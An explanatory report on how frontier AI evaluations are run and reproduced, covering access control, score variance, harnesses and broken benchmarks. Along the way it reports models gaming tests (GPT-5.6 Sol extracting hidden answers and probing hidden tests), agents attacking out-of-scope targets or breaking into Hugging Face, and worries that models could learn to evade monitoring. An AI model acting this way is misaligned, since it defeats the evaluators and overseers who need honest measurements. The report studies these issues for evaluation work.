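# Reproducibility and auditor credibility in evaluations of frontier AI models

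## How frontier models are tested and who controls access

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop these models also run them, secure them and decide who else may use them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Developers use evaluations to argue that a model is safe enough to release, and governments, customers and journalists also rely on them.

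Few readers of evaluation results can check them. Some of the most important tests use unpublished questions and run on models that only the developer holds. Third-party evaluators, organisations separate from the developer that test its models, partly remedy this. But they usually need the developer to give them access to the model, information about it and, in many cases, permission to publish.

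### One evaluation from start to finish

METR (2026), an American nonprofit, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. The test illustrates how control is divided between developer and evaluator.

| Step | In the test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim to test | Whether the model could fully automate AI research, or had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement | OpenAI defined the level; METR judged the model against it |
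| The tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of software tasks of varying length | METR |
| The model version | The final checkpoint (one saved version of the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and a "railfree" version, by its name one without the usual safeguards | OpenAI, which let METR query both through an online interface, or API |
| The harness | The software around the model, with its prompts, tools and limits; METR used a type with the name ReAct | METR, though OpenAI sent a setup guide for its own harness, Codex |
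| The grader | Checks on each submission, plus a rule for cheating | METR |
| The score | The length of task at which the model succeeds half the time | METR |
| The published conclusion | A public summary | METR wrote it; OpenAI had to approve it |

OpenAI's influence began with the claim, because the company had decided in advance what would count as "Critical," a level in the Preparedness Framework, its own rulebook for severe risks.

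To calculate a model's "50% time horizon", METR times skilled people on its tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol was difficult to grade with this procedure because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on that harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives an estimate of more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them leaves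 several of the most informative long tasks without data and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust, and it suspects that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats.

METR nevertheless reached a conclusion. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met the Critical threshold, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. So although METR controlled the tasks, the harness and the grading, its judgement still relied partly on the developer's figures.

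A non-disclosure agreement required METR to get approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing the text. METR reports an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone after their review. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so readers should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

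### Repeating a test, and what repetition leaves open

Reproduction means obtaining the same result again with the same model, questions, code and settings. Replication means reaching a consistent conclusion with a new run, new questions or a different method. Usage varies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, uses "replication testing" to describe an outsider rerunning a developer's evaluation with identical prompts and scoring, which is closer to reproduction as defined here. It uses "robustness" when outsiders apply their own methods.

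Rerunning an evaluation can expose a bug in the original code, a biased scoring method or a score that depends on a small change in the prompt. Testing the model on new questions can show that a result held only for the old ones. Neither proves that a test measures what it is meant to measure, a property researchers call construct validity.

A second team with the same model, tasks and code might well get 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol again, and 270 hours again under the more lenient rule. That would confirm METR's arithmetic but not show which figure, if either, describes the model's ability. Replication has a similar limit. If two laboratories write separate quizzes about pathogens and a model does well on both, the results agree, but both quizzes may measure knowledge of general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum gives this example and another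 from cybersecurity, where "capture the flag" exercises (contests to find a hidden string in a vulnerable system) may test puzzle-solving more than the ability to carry out real attacks.

Settling such doubts requires examining the test's design, which the Forum calls methodology review. Reviewers ask whether the tasks resemble the harmful work, whether they cover enough of its steps, and whether their difficulty is right for the threshold. This review cannot catch errors that arise only when the test runs, so a well-supported result needs both kinds of check.

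### Readers who can rerun a test and readers who cannot

Consider a public benchmark on a downloadable model. A sceptic can fetch the model's weights, the questions and the scoring code, and run everything on rented computers. If the published score is wrong, the sceptic will probably find out, and it hardly matters whether the original tester was careless, biased or in the developer's pay. The reader needs very little trust in the tester, because anyone with the skill and the money can take the tester's place. (The worry about construct validity remains, but the reader can at least look at the questions.)

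Suppose an evaluator tests whether an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon. The model is on the developer's servers. The evaluator keeps the questions secret because publishing them might help people who want to build such a weapon, and might also put the answers into the training data of later models. The report omits the model's best answers for the same reasons. Readers get a sentence or two, perhaps with a number, and cannot run the test themselves. They must trust that the test took place as described, that the model tested is the one now on sale, and that nobody left out an inconvenient result.

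Outsiders get partial access to a closed model once it is on sale. They can send it their own questions, but they cannot inspect its weights or be sure of its exact version. METR's record suggests that the type of model strongly affects whether METR tests it without the developer's involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 in fifteen entries. Twelve are labeled "Partnership". The three labeled "No company involvement" all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families whose developers publish weights.

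Repeating an evaluation is most valuable in the cases where it is hardest to arrange. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold, such as a finding that a model falls just short of dangerous ability in autonomous AI research. It concedes that the necessary materials, a near-identical version of the model and full documentation that includes the prompts and scoring rubrics, are often difficult to get. Trade secrets, cost and the randomness of the models' output all make repeating an evaluation harder.

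Developers had also promised little third-party replication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% on this measure. The framework provided for outside testing when OpenAI judged that a release warranted it. It did not explicitly commit the company to having anyone repeat its evaluations, except in a deeper assessment that OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group could request.

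### Evaluators, auditors and the grounds for believing them

An evaluator runs tests, while an auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against evidence or a standard, whether or not it also runs tests. METR does both. Its work on GPT-5.6 Sol was an evaluation. In its review of OpenAI's research on gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, METR (2025) acted more like an auditor. OpenAI had tested whether malicious fine-tuning (further training by someone with bad intentions) could bring the model up to OpenAI's "High" level of biological, chemical or cyber risk. METR examined OpenAI's method using an early draft of the paper and preliminary results. It did not assess the model overall or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. A reader told only that METR "reviewed" the model could easily assume it had done more.

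AI auditing is somewhat less standardized than the comparison with financial auditing suggests. An accountant checks a company's books against published accounting rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends something similar for AI, with predefined criteria for what counts as sufficient evidence and enough documentation for another auditor to reproduce the approach and verify the results. It also says that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria yet exists. For now, AI auditors have to choose many of the criteria themselves.

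Readers who cannot repeat the work can still have good reason to believe an evaluator or auditor. The reason may be that the evaluator or auditor is competent, is independent or has enough evidence, but strength in one of these areas does not make up for weakness in another.

Competent evaluators need to know both the subject and how to test models. A biologist may know exactly which laboratory steps are hard but still fail to get the best work out of a model, so the test will underestimate the danger. Testing methods also change quickly. OpenAI notes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and simply asked them questions. A model that works for hours with software tools needs a different kind of test and testers with different skills.

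*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators use their own judgement about methods and findings, and publish them, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. The paper also requires that evaluators be able to run the tests and keep repeating them over time.

Adan and colleagues' most useful distinction is between control of a test's design and control of its infrastructure, meaning the computers, funds and model access it runs on. In 2025, staff at Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing for an international test of AI agents and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of them running any model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, the researchers found that control of design without control of infrastructure never brought more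 than partial independence. The sample is small, the researchers coded it from public documents, and most of the projects had far less money than METR. Even so, the pattern fits the GPT-5.6 Sol case well, because METR designed the test but OpenAI controlled access to the model.

Even a capable and honest evaluator may not have seen enough evidence. METR worried that further training might teach OpenAI's models to evade the company's monitoring rather than to behave better. It wrote that traditional testing before release cannot settle this question, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

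A public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), addresses all of these grounds. Its more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators have deep technical expertise, no other significant business with the developer, and no pay that depends on their findings. They also ask for openness about methods and the nature of the evaluators' access.

### Who the evaluators are

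The best-known evaluators are specialist research organisations. METR studies what models can do autonomously. It takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts model access and free usage from them. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model might covertly work against its developer's intentions, and the nonprofit SecureBio covers biological risks. Governments have their own bodies, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Commercial firms include Scale AI, Accenture's AI business Faculty and the start-up Gray Swan. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.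 It is also releasing twelve benchmarks developed with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. One Nvidia model came last on resistance to hidden malicious instructions.

### From the pilots of 2023 to the commitments of autumn 2026

METR began as ARC Evals, a project within the Alignment Research Center, and published its first report, on early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, in March 2023. It became a separate nonprofit named METR that December. Such tests were informal pilots, conducted by invitation. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and days later several of them announced the Frontier Model Forum. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected in Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* that this was like asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change.

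Companies made promises about safety testing faster than they gave outside evaluators access to their models. METR's list of evaluations has no entry between March 2023 and August 2024. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, pledging to assess risks and to be open about how they did so. Within two weeks, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a letter saying that companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks with governments, and none to share it with civil society (Computer Weekly, *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, 2024).

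Outside testing became more regular in 2025. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the firm Pattern Labs. METR also began assessing developers' safety arguments as well as models' capabilities. In October 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents inside the companies. The participants gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

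That July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and outside scrutiny became a public issue. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI followed within days, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By the end of the month, leading developers had signed a voluntary White House accord that included external auditors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own risk staff. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its plan for evaluators who work inside the company, and, like Anthropic,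 it chose the evaluators itself, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

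## Why repeated tests give different scores

Two teams can test the same model on the same tasks and report scores several points apart even if neither made a mistake. Part of the gap is chance, and the rest comes from decisions that cannot be seen in the score alone, such as how much the model may write, what information the harness keeps available to it, and what the grader counts as a success. To judge whether a new result contradicts an old one, readers should work out how much of the difference chance could explain before looking for other causes.

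### Randomness in a model's output

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software picks unlikely tokens more often at higher temperatures, and at temperature zero it always picks the most probable one.

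Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that should make the answers identical. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave a downloadable Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

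The underlying cause is that computers store these numbers with limited precision and have to round them, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one ranks higher and so change the rest of the answer.

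Thinking Machines attributes the variation to batch size, which can change the order in which the software adds numbers. When its researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected this order, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Engineers often blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines points out that the same multiplication, run 1,000 times on the same chip, gives exactly the same result each time. In a speed test on a smaller model, the better version of the new software took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. Evaluators who reach a closed model over the internet can't make this change themselves or control how busy the developer's servers are.

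An agent, a model that works through many steps with software tools, may choose a different command early on and end up with a different result. Rewording a correct quiz answer, by contrast, would not affect its score. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had two models attempt 79 hacking puzzles ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. One model had mixed results on 49% of the puzzles, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. The other had mixed results on 57%. An evaluator who ran each puzzle once would have recorded a pass or fail for each and missed this variation.

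### How large a gap chance can produce

Evan Miller of Anthropic set out the statistics for such cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool of similar questions. A score is then uncertain for two reasons. A different sample of questions might have been easier or harder, and a different run on the same questions might have gone better or worse. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of the combined error. For a model that passes a share p of n independent questions, it is

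SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

Suppose now that two scores come from the same questions, with standard errors a and b. The standard error of their difference is

SE of the difference = √(a² + b² − 2rab)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of results, question by question. It is positive if both runs tend to succeed on the same questions and fail on the same questions. In that case an unusually easy set of questions raises both scores, and much of that luck cancels out in the subtraction. Setting r to zero gives the formula for independent scores. A reader who has only the two totals cannot calculate r and has to use this more cautious version.

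For example, one evaluator scores a model at 60% and another scores it at 52% on the same 100 tasks. The standard errors are 4.9 and 5.0 points. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7.0 points, and the 95% interval around the eight-point gap runs from roughly −6 to +22. If the two sets of task results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to about 4.9 points and the interval runs from roughly −2 to +18. Both intervals include zero, so neither analysis shows a failed replication at the usual 5% level.

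The two scores don't show that the evaluators agree, either. The true gap could still be large, and 100 tasks are too few to tell. A correlation of 0.5 means that the model solved about 43 tasks in both runs, 17 only in the run that scored 60%, 9 only in the run that scored 52%, and 31 in neither. An eight-point gap would be statistically significant only if the correlation were about 0.66 or higher. By Miller's sample-size formula, a team would need about 300 tasks at a correlation of 0.5 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true eight-point difference, and about 600 if the results were uncorrelated.

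The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent of one another, and in many tests they are not. A reading test may have a dozen questions about each passage, and a multilingual test may contain the same problem in ten languages. A model that misunderstands one passage may fail all its questions. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for questions in the same group, or cluster:

Clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

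Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in a group, s̄ is the average score on the whole test, and the sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. If the model tends to do well or badly on whole groups at once, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and in Miller's data on Anthropic models, the correction raised its standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. If the 100 tasks in the example above came in 20 groups of five, and the model always passed or failed a whole group, the test would have only 20 independent results and the standard error of the 60% score would be about 11 points.

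Running each question several times reduces only the part of the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. Miller considers a hypothetical test in which the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. Two runs per question reduce the variance, the square of the standard error, by a third, and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remainder depends on which questions are in the test. Seah and colleagues found a similar limit in practice with the hacking puzzles, where the uncertainty in success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

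Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make repeated runs agree, unless the low temperature is itself of interest. At temperature zero, a model with a 70% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly always gets it right, and one with a 30% chance always gets it wrong. Repeated runs then match, but in his example a single run's score is exactly as uncertain as before, and averaging over more runs no longer reduces that uncertainty. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score. If a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between one third and 100% across questions, its expected score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero, although its weights are the same.

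### One model, two harnesses

Some gaps between scores are far too large to be due to chance. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of games.

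ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. During a game, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. These features preserve the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

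The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% was at "max" and the 99.9% at "high". The full results, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars, allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
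|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At the same effort setting, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 36 points at "max" and 80 points at "low". With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly affects the score. This suggests that Astra scored lower in the Standard harness mainly because it lost its earlier reasoning. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort setting, so the higher scores did not come from a bigger budget.

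Much of the press coverage ignored the difference. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely repeated comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement. TNW, a technology news site, admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. OpenAI's launch announcement quoted an ARC Prize representative as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity, because it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize's own account, Astra achieved that result with the Provider Adapter.

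Both scores are correct, and which one to use depends on the claim. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, since it tests them all under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter better shows what a customer with OpenAI's tools could achieve with Astra. The Provider Adapter score matters more for a test of dangerous abilities, because people who want to misuse a model will not restrict themselves to a minimal harness. An evaluator who uses only a minimal harness may conclude that the model is well below a safety threshold when it is already above it.

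ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third setup, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. Astra built parsers, planners and search programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and cautions against comparing them with its human results because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

Not every change of harness has such an effect. In the hacking tests, Seah and colleagues added instructions to reason step by step in some runs and removed one of the agents' tools in others. Neither change had a significant effect on the success rate, but both were mild. An agent that lost one of its two ways of running commands, Bash or Python, could often manage with the other, and neither change affected the model's memory. Evaluators may not know in advance which settings matter for a particular model, which is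 a good reason to record all of them.

### Rules and graders that decide what counts as success

The three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours) came from a single set of runs. They differ only because METR scored cheating differently for each. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

The 95% interval around the lowest estimate ends at 40 hours, so it contains neither of the other two. The interval accounts for chance variation in the runs and tasks but assumes a fixed scoring rule. More runs would narrow it without bringing the three estimates closer together. The choice of scoring rule also affects how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos,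 while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is defensible, since a model that copies the expected answer has not shown that it can do the work. But the rule assumes that the model would have failed without cheating, which may be wrong. Discarding runs with cheating avoids this assumption but loses some of the most informative tasks. METR published all three figures, which at least lets readers see how much the score depends on the rule.

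Errors in an automatic grader can go unnoticed for years, because the grader makes the same mistake every time and each rerun appears to confirm the score. One example is SWE-bench, a popular family of coding benchmarks. Each task comes from a problem that programmers reported and fixed in an open-source project. The model receives the problem description and the old code, and writes a fix. Hidden tests, mostly taken from the original project, then check whether the fix works.

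In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to filter out bad tasks and published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it abandoned that benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

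- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description did not mention. One task concerned pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a perfectly good fix failed if its author had called the function something else.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One original fix had solved three separate problems in a mathematics library. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
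- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI audited only 138 of the 500 tasks, and about 82 of those were close to impossible for a model that had never seen the answers. Such a model could hardly have scored above 84% on the full set. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

Faulty tests also favor models that have memorized the answers. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description never explicitly asked for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning drew on the project's later release notes, which mention the parameter. Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, helped GPT-5.2 pass tests that an equally skilled model new to the project would have failed.

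OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then found that it had similar problems. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each of these and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each one. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

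Some faults raised scores because the tests covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes passed. The engineers named this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and nothing else gets 72.6%. The top score of 80.3% therefore means that the model also passed a good number of broken tasks, through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

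OpenAI is an interested party because it competes on the benchmarks it audited. But the tasks it discusses are public, so anyone can check that the pyreverse tests import a function the task description doesn't name. An outsider could not check a secret test this way.

Many safety tests cannot use automatic checks of this kind, because someone has to judge whether an agent behaved well. Evaluators increasingly give this job to another model. Seah and colleagues compared two such graders with human reviewers on tasks about fraud and leaks of private information, in nine languages. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with the humans about pass or fail in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other in 23% to 41%. When an agent started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question, the human reviewers failed it for partly complying, but some of the model graders passed it.

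The model graders were usually more lenient than the humans, although both were stricter in Mandarin. The humans judged that one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. A grader that disagrees with people on a quarter of the tasks, always in the same direction, could shift a score by as much as the difference between the two agents. The human judgments were an imperfect standard, since the humans disagreed among themselves about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

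### Repetitions by separate teams

Some published studies try to repeat a developer's result, though they are less common than new tests. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that CAIS reproduced OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4 to check its own setup before ranking models on the benchmark. CAIS used OpenAI's own coding harness, fixed several faults in the testing software, and documented its hardware, because infrastructure can affect coding scores. The matching score is good evidence that OpenAI reported its result accurately. The repeat test could not reveal that about 30% of the tasks were broken, because CAIS used the same tasks and tests as OpenAI.

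Governments have organised three joint exercises through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science), mainly to learn why evaluators disagree.

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B in a pilot exercise. The model's weights can be downloaded, so no team depended on the developer's servers. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British test and 89.9% in the Singaporean test.

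The teams then shared their code and output logs and went through the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to different limits on its length. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%. The American and British scores still differed by 1.6 points. If the reported margins are standard errors and the scores are independent, that is about two standard errors of the difference, so a small real discrepancy may remain.

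On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 82.7. The Singaporean team gave basic instructions with four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The British team gave basic instructions without examples, and the model scored 73.3. These are F1 scores, which combine how much of an answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. Debugging could not have removed the differences, since nobody had made an error. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests that evaluators report the spread of scores across different prompts, to show more fully what the model can do.

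Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. The participants used a single model as a grader. After feedback from the exercise, the network moved to two models and kept their verdicts off the main sheet that the human reviewers filled in, so that they would not influence the reviewers.

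The third exercise, which the network first published in July 2025, tested agents. For the part on fraud and leaks, the institutes mostly divided the work rather than repeating each other's tests. The Singaporean institute ran the main tests, once for each model and language, and the other institutes translated the 156 tasks and reviewed the results. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. Some of the agents' failures also had more to do with the test than with the agents. The tools were simulated, and one, an imitation of the code-sharing site GitHub, could not process a common search command that the agents kept trying to use.

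The part on hacking came closer to repetition. Three members ran these tests, the EU's AI Office and the British and Australian institutes, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). All three began with identical settings on the same two models to make sure their systems matched, and then each changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark made the most difference by far. Success rates were much lower on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles, than on InterCode's 79 puzzles.

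Doubling one model's limit of 2.5 million tokens hardly improved its success rate on Cybench, even though it had reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. It was using up its tokens on approaches that led nowhere. Higher temperatures lowered the same model's success rate but had no clear effect on the other model. Seah and colleagues think this may be because the software running the second model chose only from the 64 most probable tokens, which limited the randomness at any temperature. Repeating the test would therefore require matching this restriction as well as the temperature.

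### What a second team needs to know

Evaluators often publish only the total score, but the results for each task are far more useful to anyone trying to repeat their work. If a team reruns an evaluation that gave 60% and gets 52%, it can't tell from the scores alone whether chance could explain the gap. If the original report also gives the number of tasks, the team can calculate the standard error for independent scores. If the report gives a pass or fail for each task, the team can use the more precise paired formula and see which tasks caused the difference. If it includes the transcripts, the team can look for faults like the one in the software that misread Llama's answers.

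To repeat the run itself, a team needs a record of the following:

| Part of the test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, any compression of the weights (quantization), reasoning effort, safeguards on or off |
| Sampling | Temperature, other limits on the choice of tokens, number of attempts per task |
| Harness | Code, prompts, tools, what the model can remember between steps, limits on tokens and time |
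| Computers | Hardware or cloud provider, version of the software that runs the model |
| Tasks | Version of the benchmark, number of tasks, which tasks belong together |
| Grader | Code or instructions, how it extracts an answer, its rate of agreement with human reviewers |
| Scoring | Treatment of cheating, crashes and missing answers; whether one success in several attempts is enough |

The method used to combine repeated attempts can change a score greatly. If a model solves a puzzle in three attempts out of ten, its average on that puzzle is 30%, but a rule called pass@10 counts the puzzle as solved because it requires only one success in ten. In the hacking tests, one of the models had mixed results across attempts on more than half of the InterCode puzzles. An average is a better measure of a model's reliability, while pass@10 is more useful for questions such as whether an attacker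 with time to spare could break into a system.

Even with a complete record, evaluators can pick the settings that give the result they like. The institutes in the first joint exercise discussed agreeing on how to report negative findings, and pre-registration, in which a team writes down its method before it sees any results. METR's rule on cheating partly served the same purpose as pre-registration, because it was already the standard method when GPT-5.6 Sol produced its awkward results. Pre-registration also makes a disagreement easier to interpret, since a second team can follow the original plan and then change one setting at a time. To do this, the second team needs access to the same version of the model and to the questions, which it often can't get for frontier models.

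## Obtaining the same model and the same questions

A team that wants to repeat an evaluation of a closed model usually has to use the version its developer currently sells. That version may have different weights, safeguards or serving software from the one the first team tested, even if it has the same name. The questions can be just as hard to get, because evaluators often have good reasons to keep them secret.

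### The tested model and the model on sale

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the public could not use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI tested the model before its release, with its cyber classifiers (programs that block activity that looks like hacking) switched off. AISI gave the model simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often it attacked targets outside the task's scope. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

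Outsiders would also struggle to copy the rest of the set-up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the release, reports that the model had no real network access. Other language models simulated the result of every command, using an internal version of a program called Inspect Petri.

Customers, by contrast, get Astra with several layers of protection. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers and looks for abuse afterwards. If an outsider repeated AISI's tasks on the public model and saw no attacks, the result would not contradict AISI's, because the outsider would have tested the model with all these protections in place. AISI measured what the model does when no classifier stops it, which matters if the classifiers fail or someone steals the weights.

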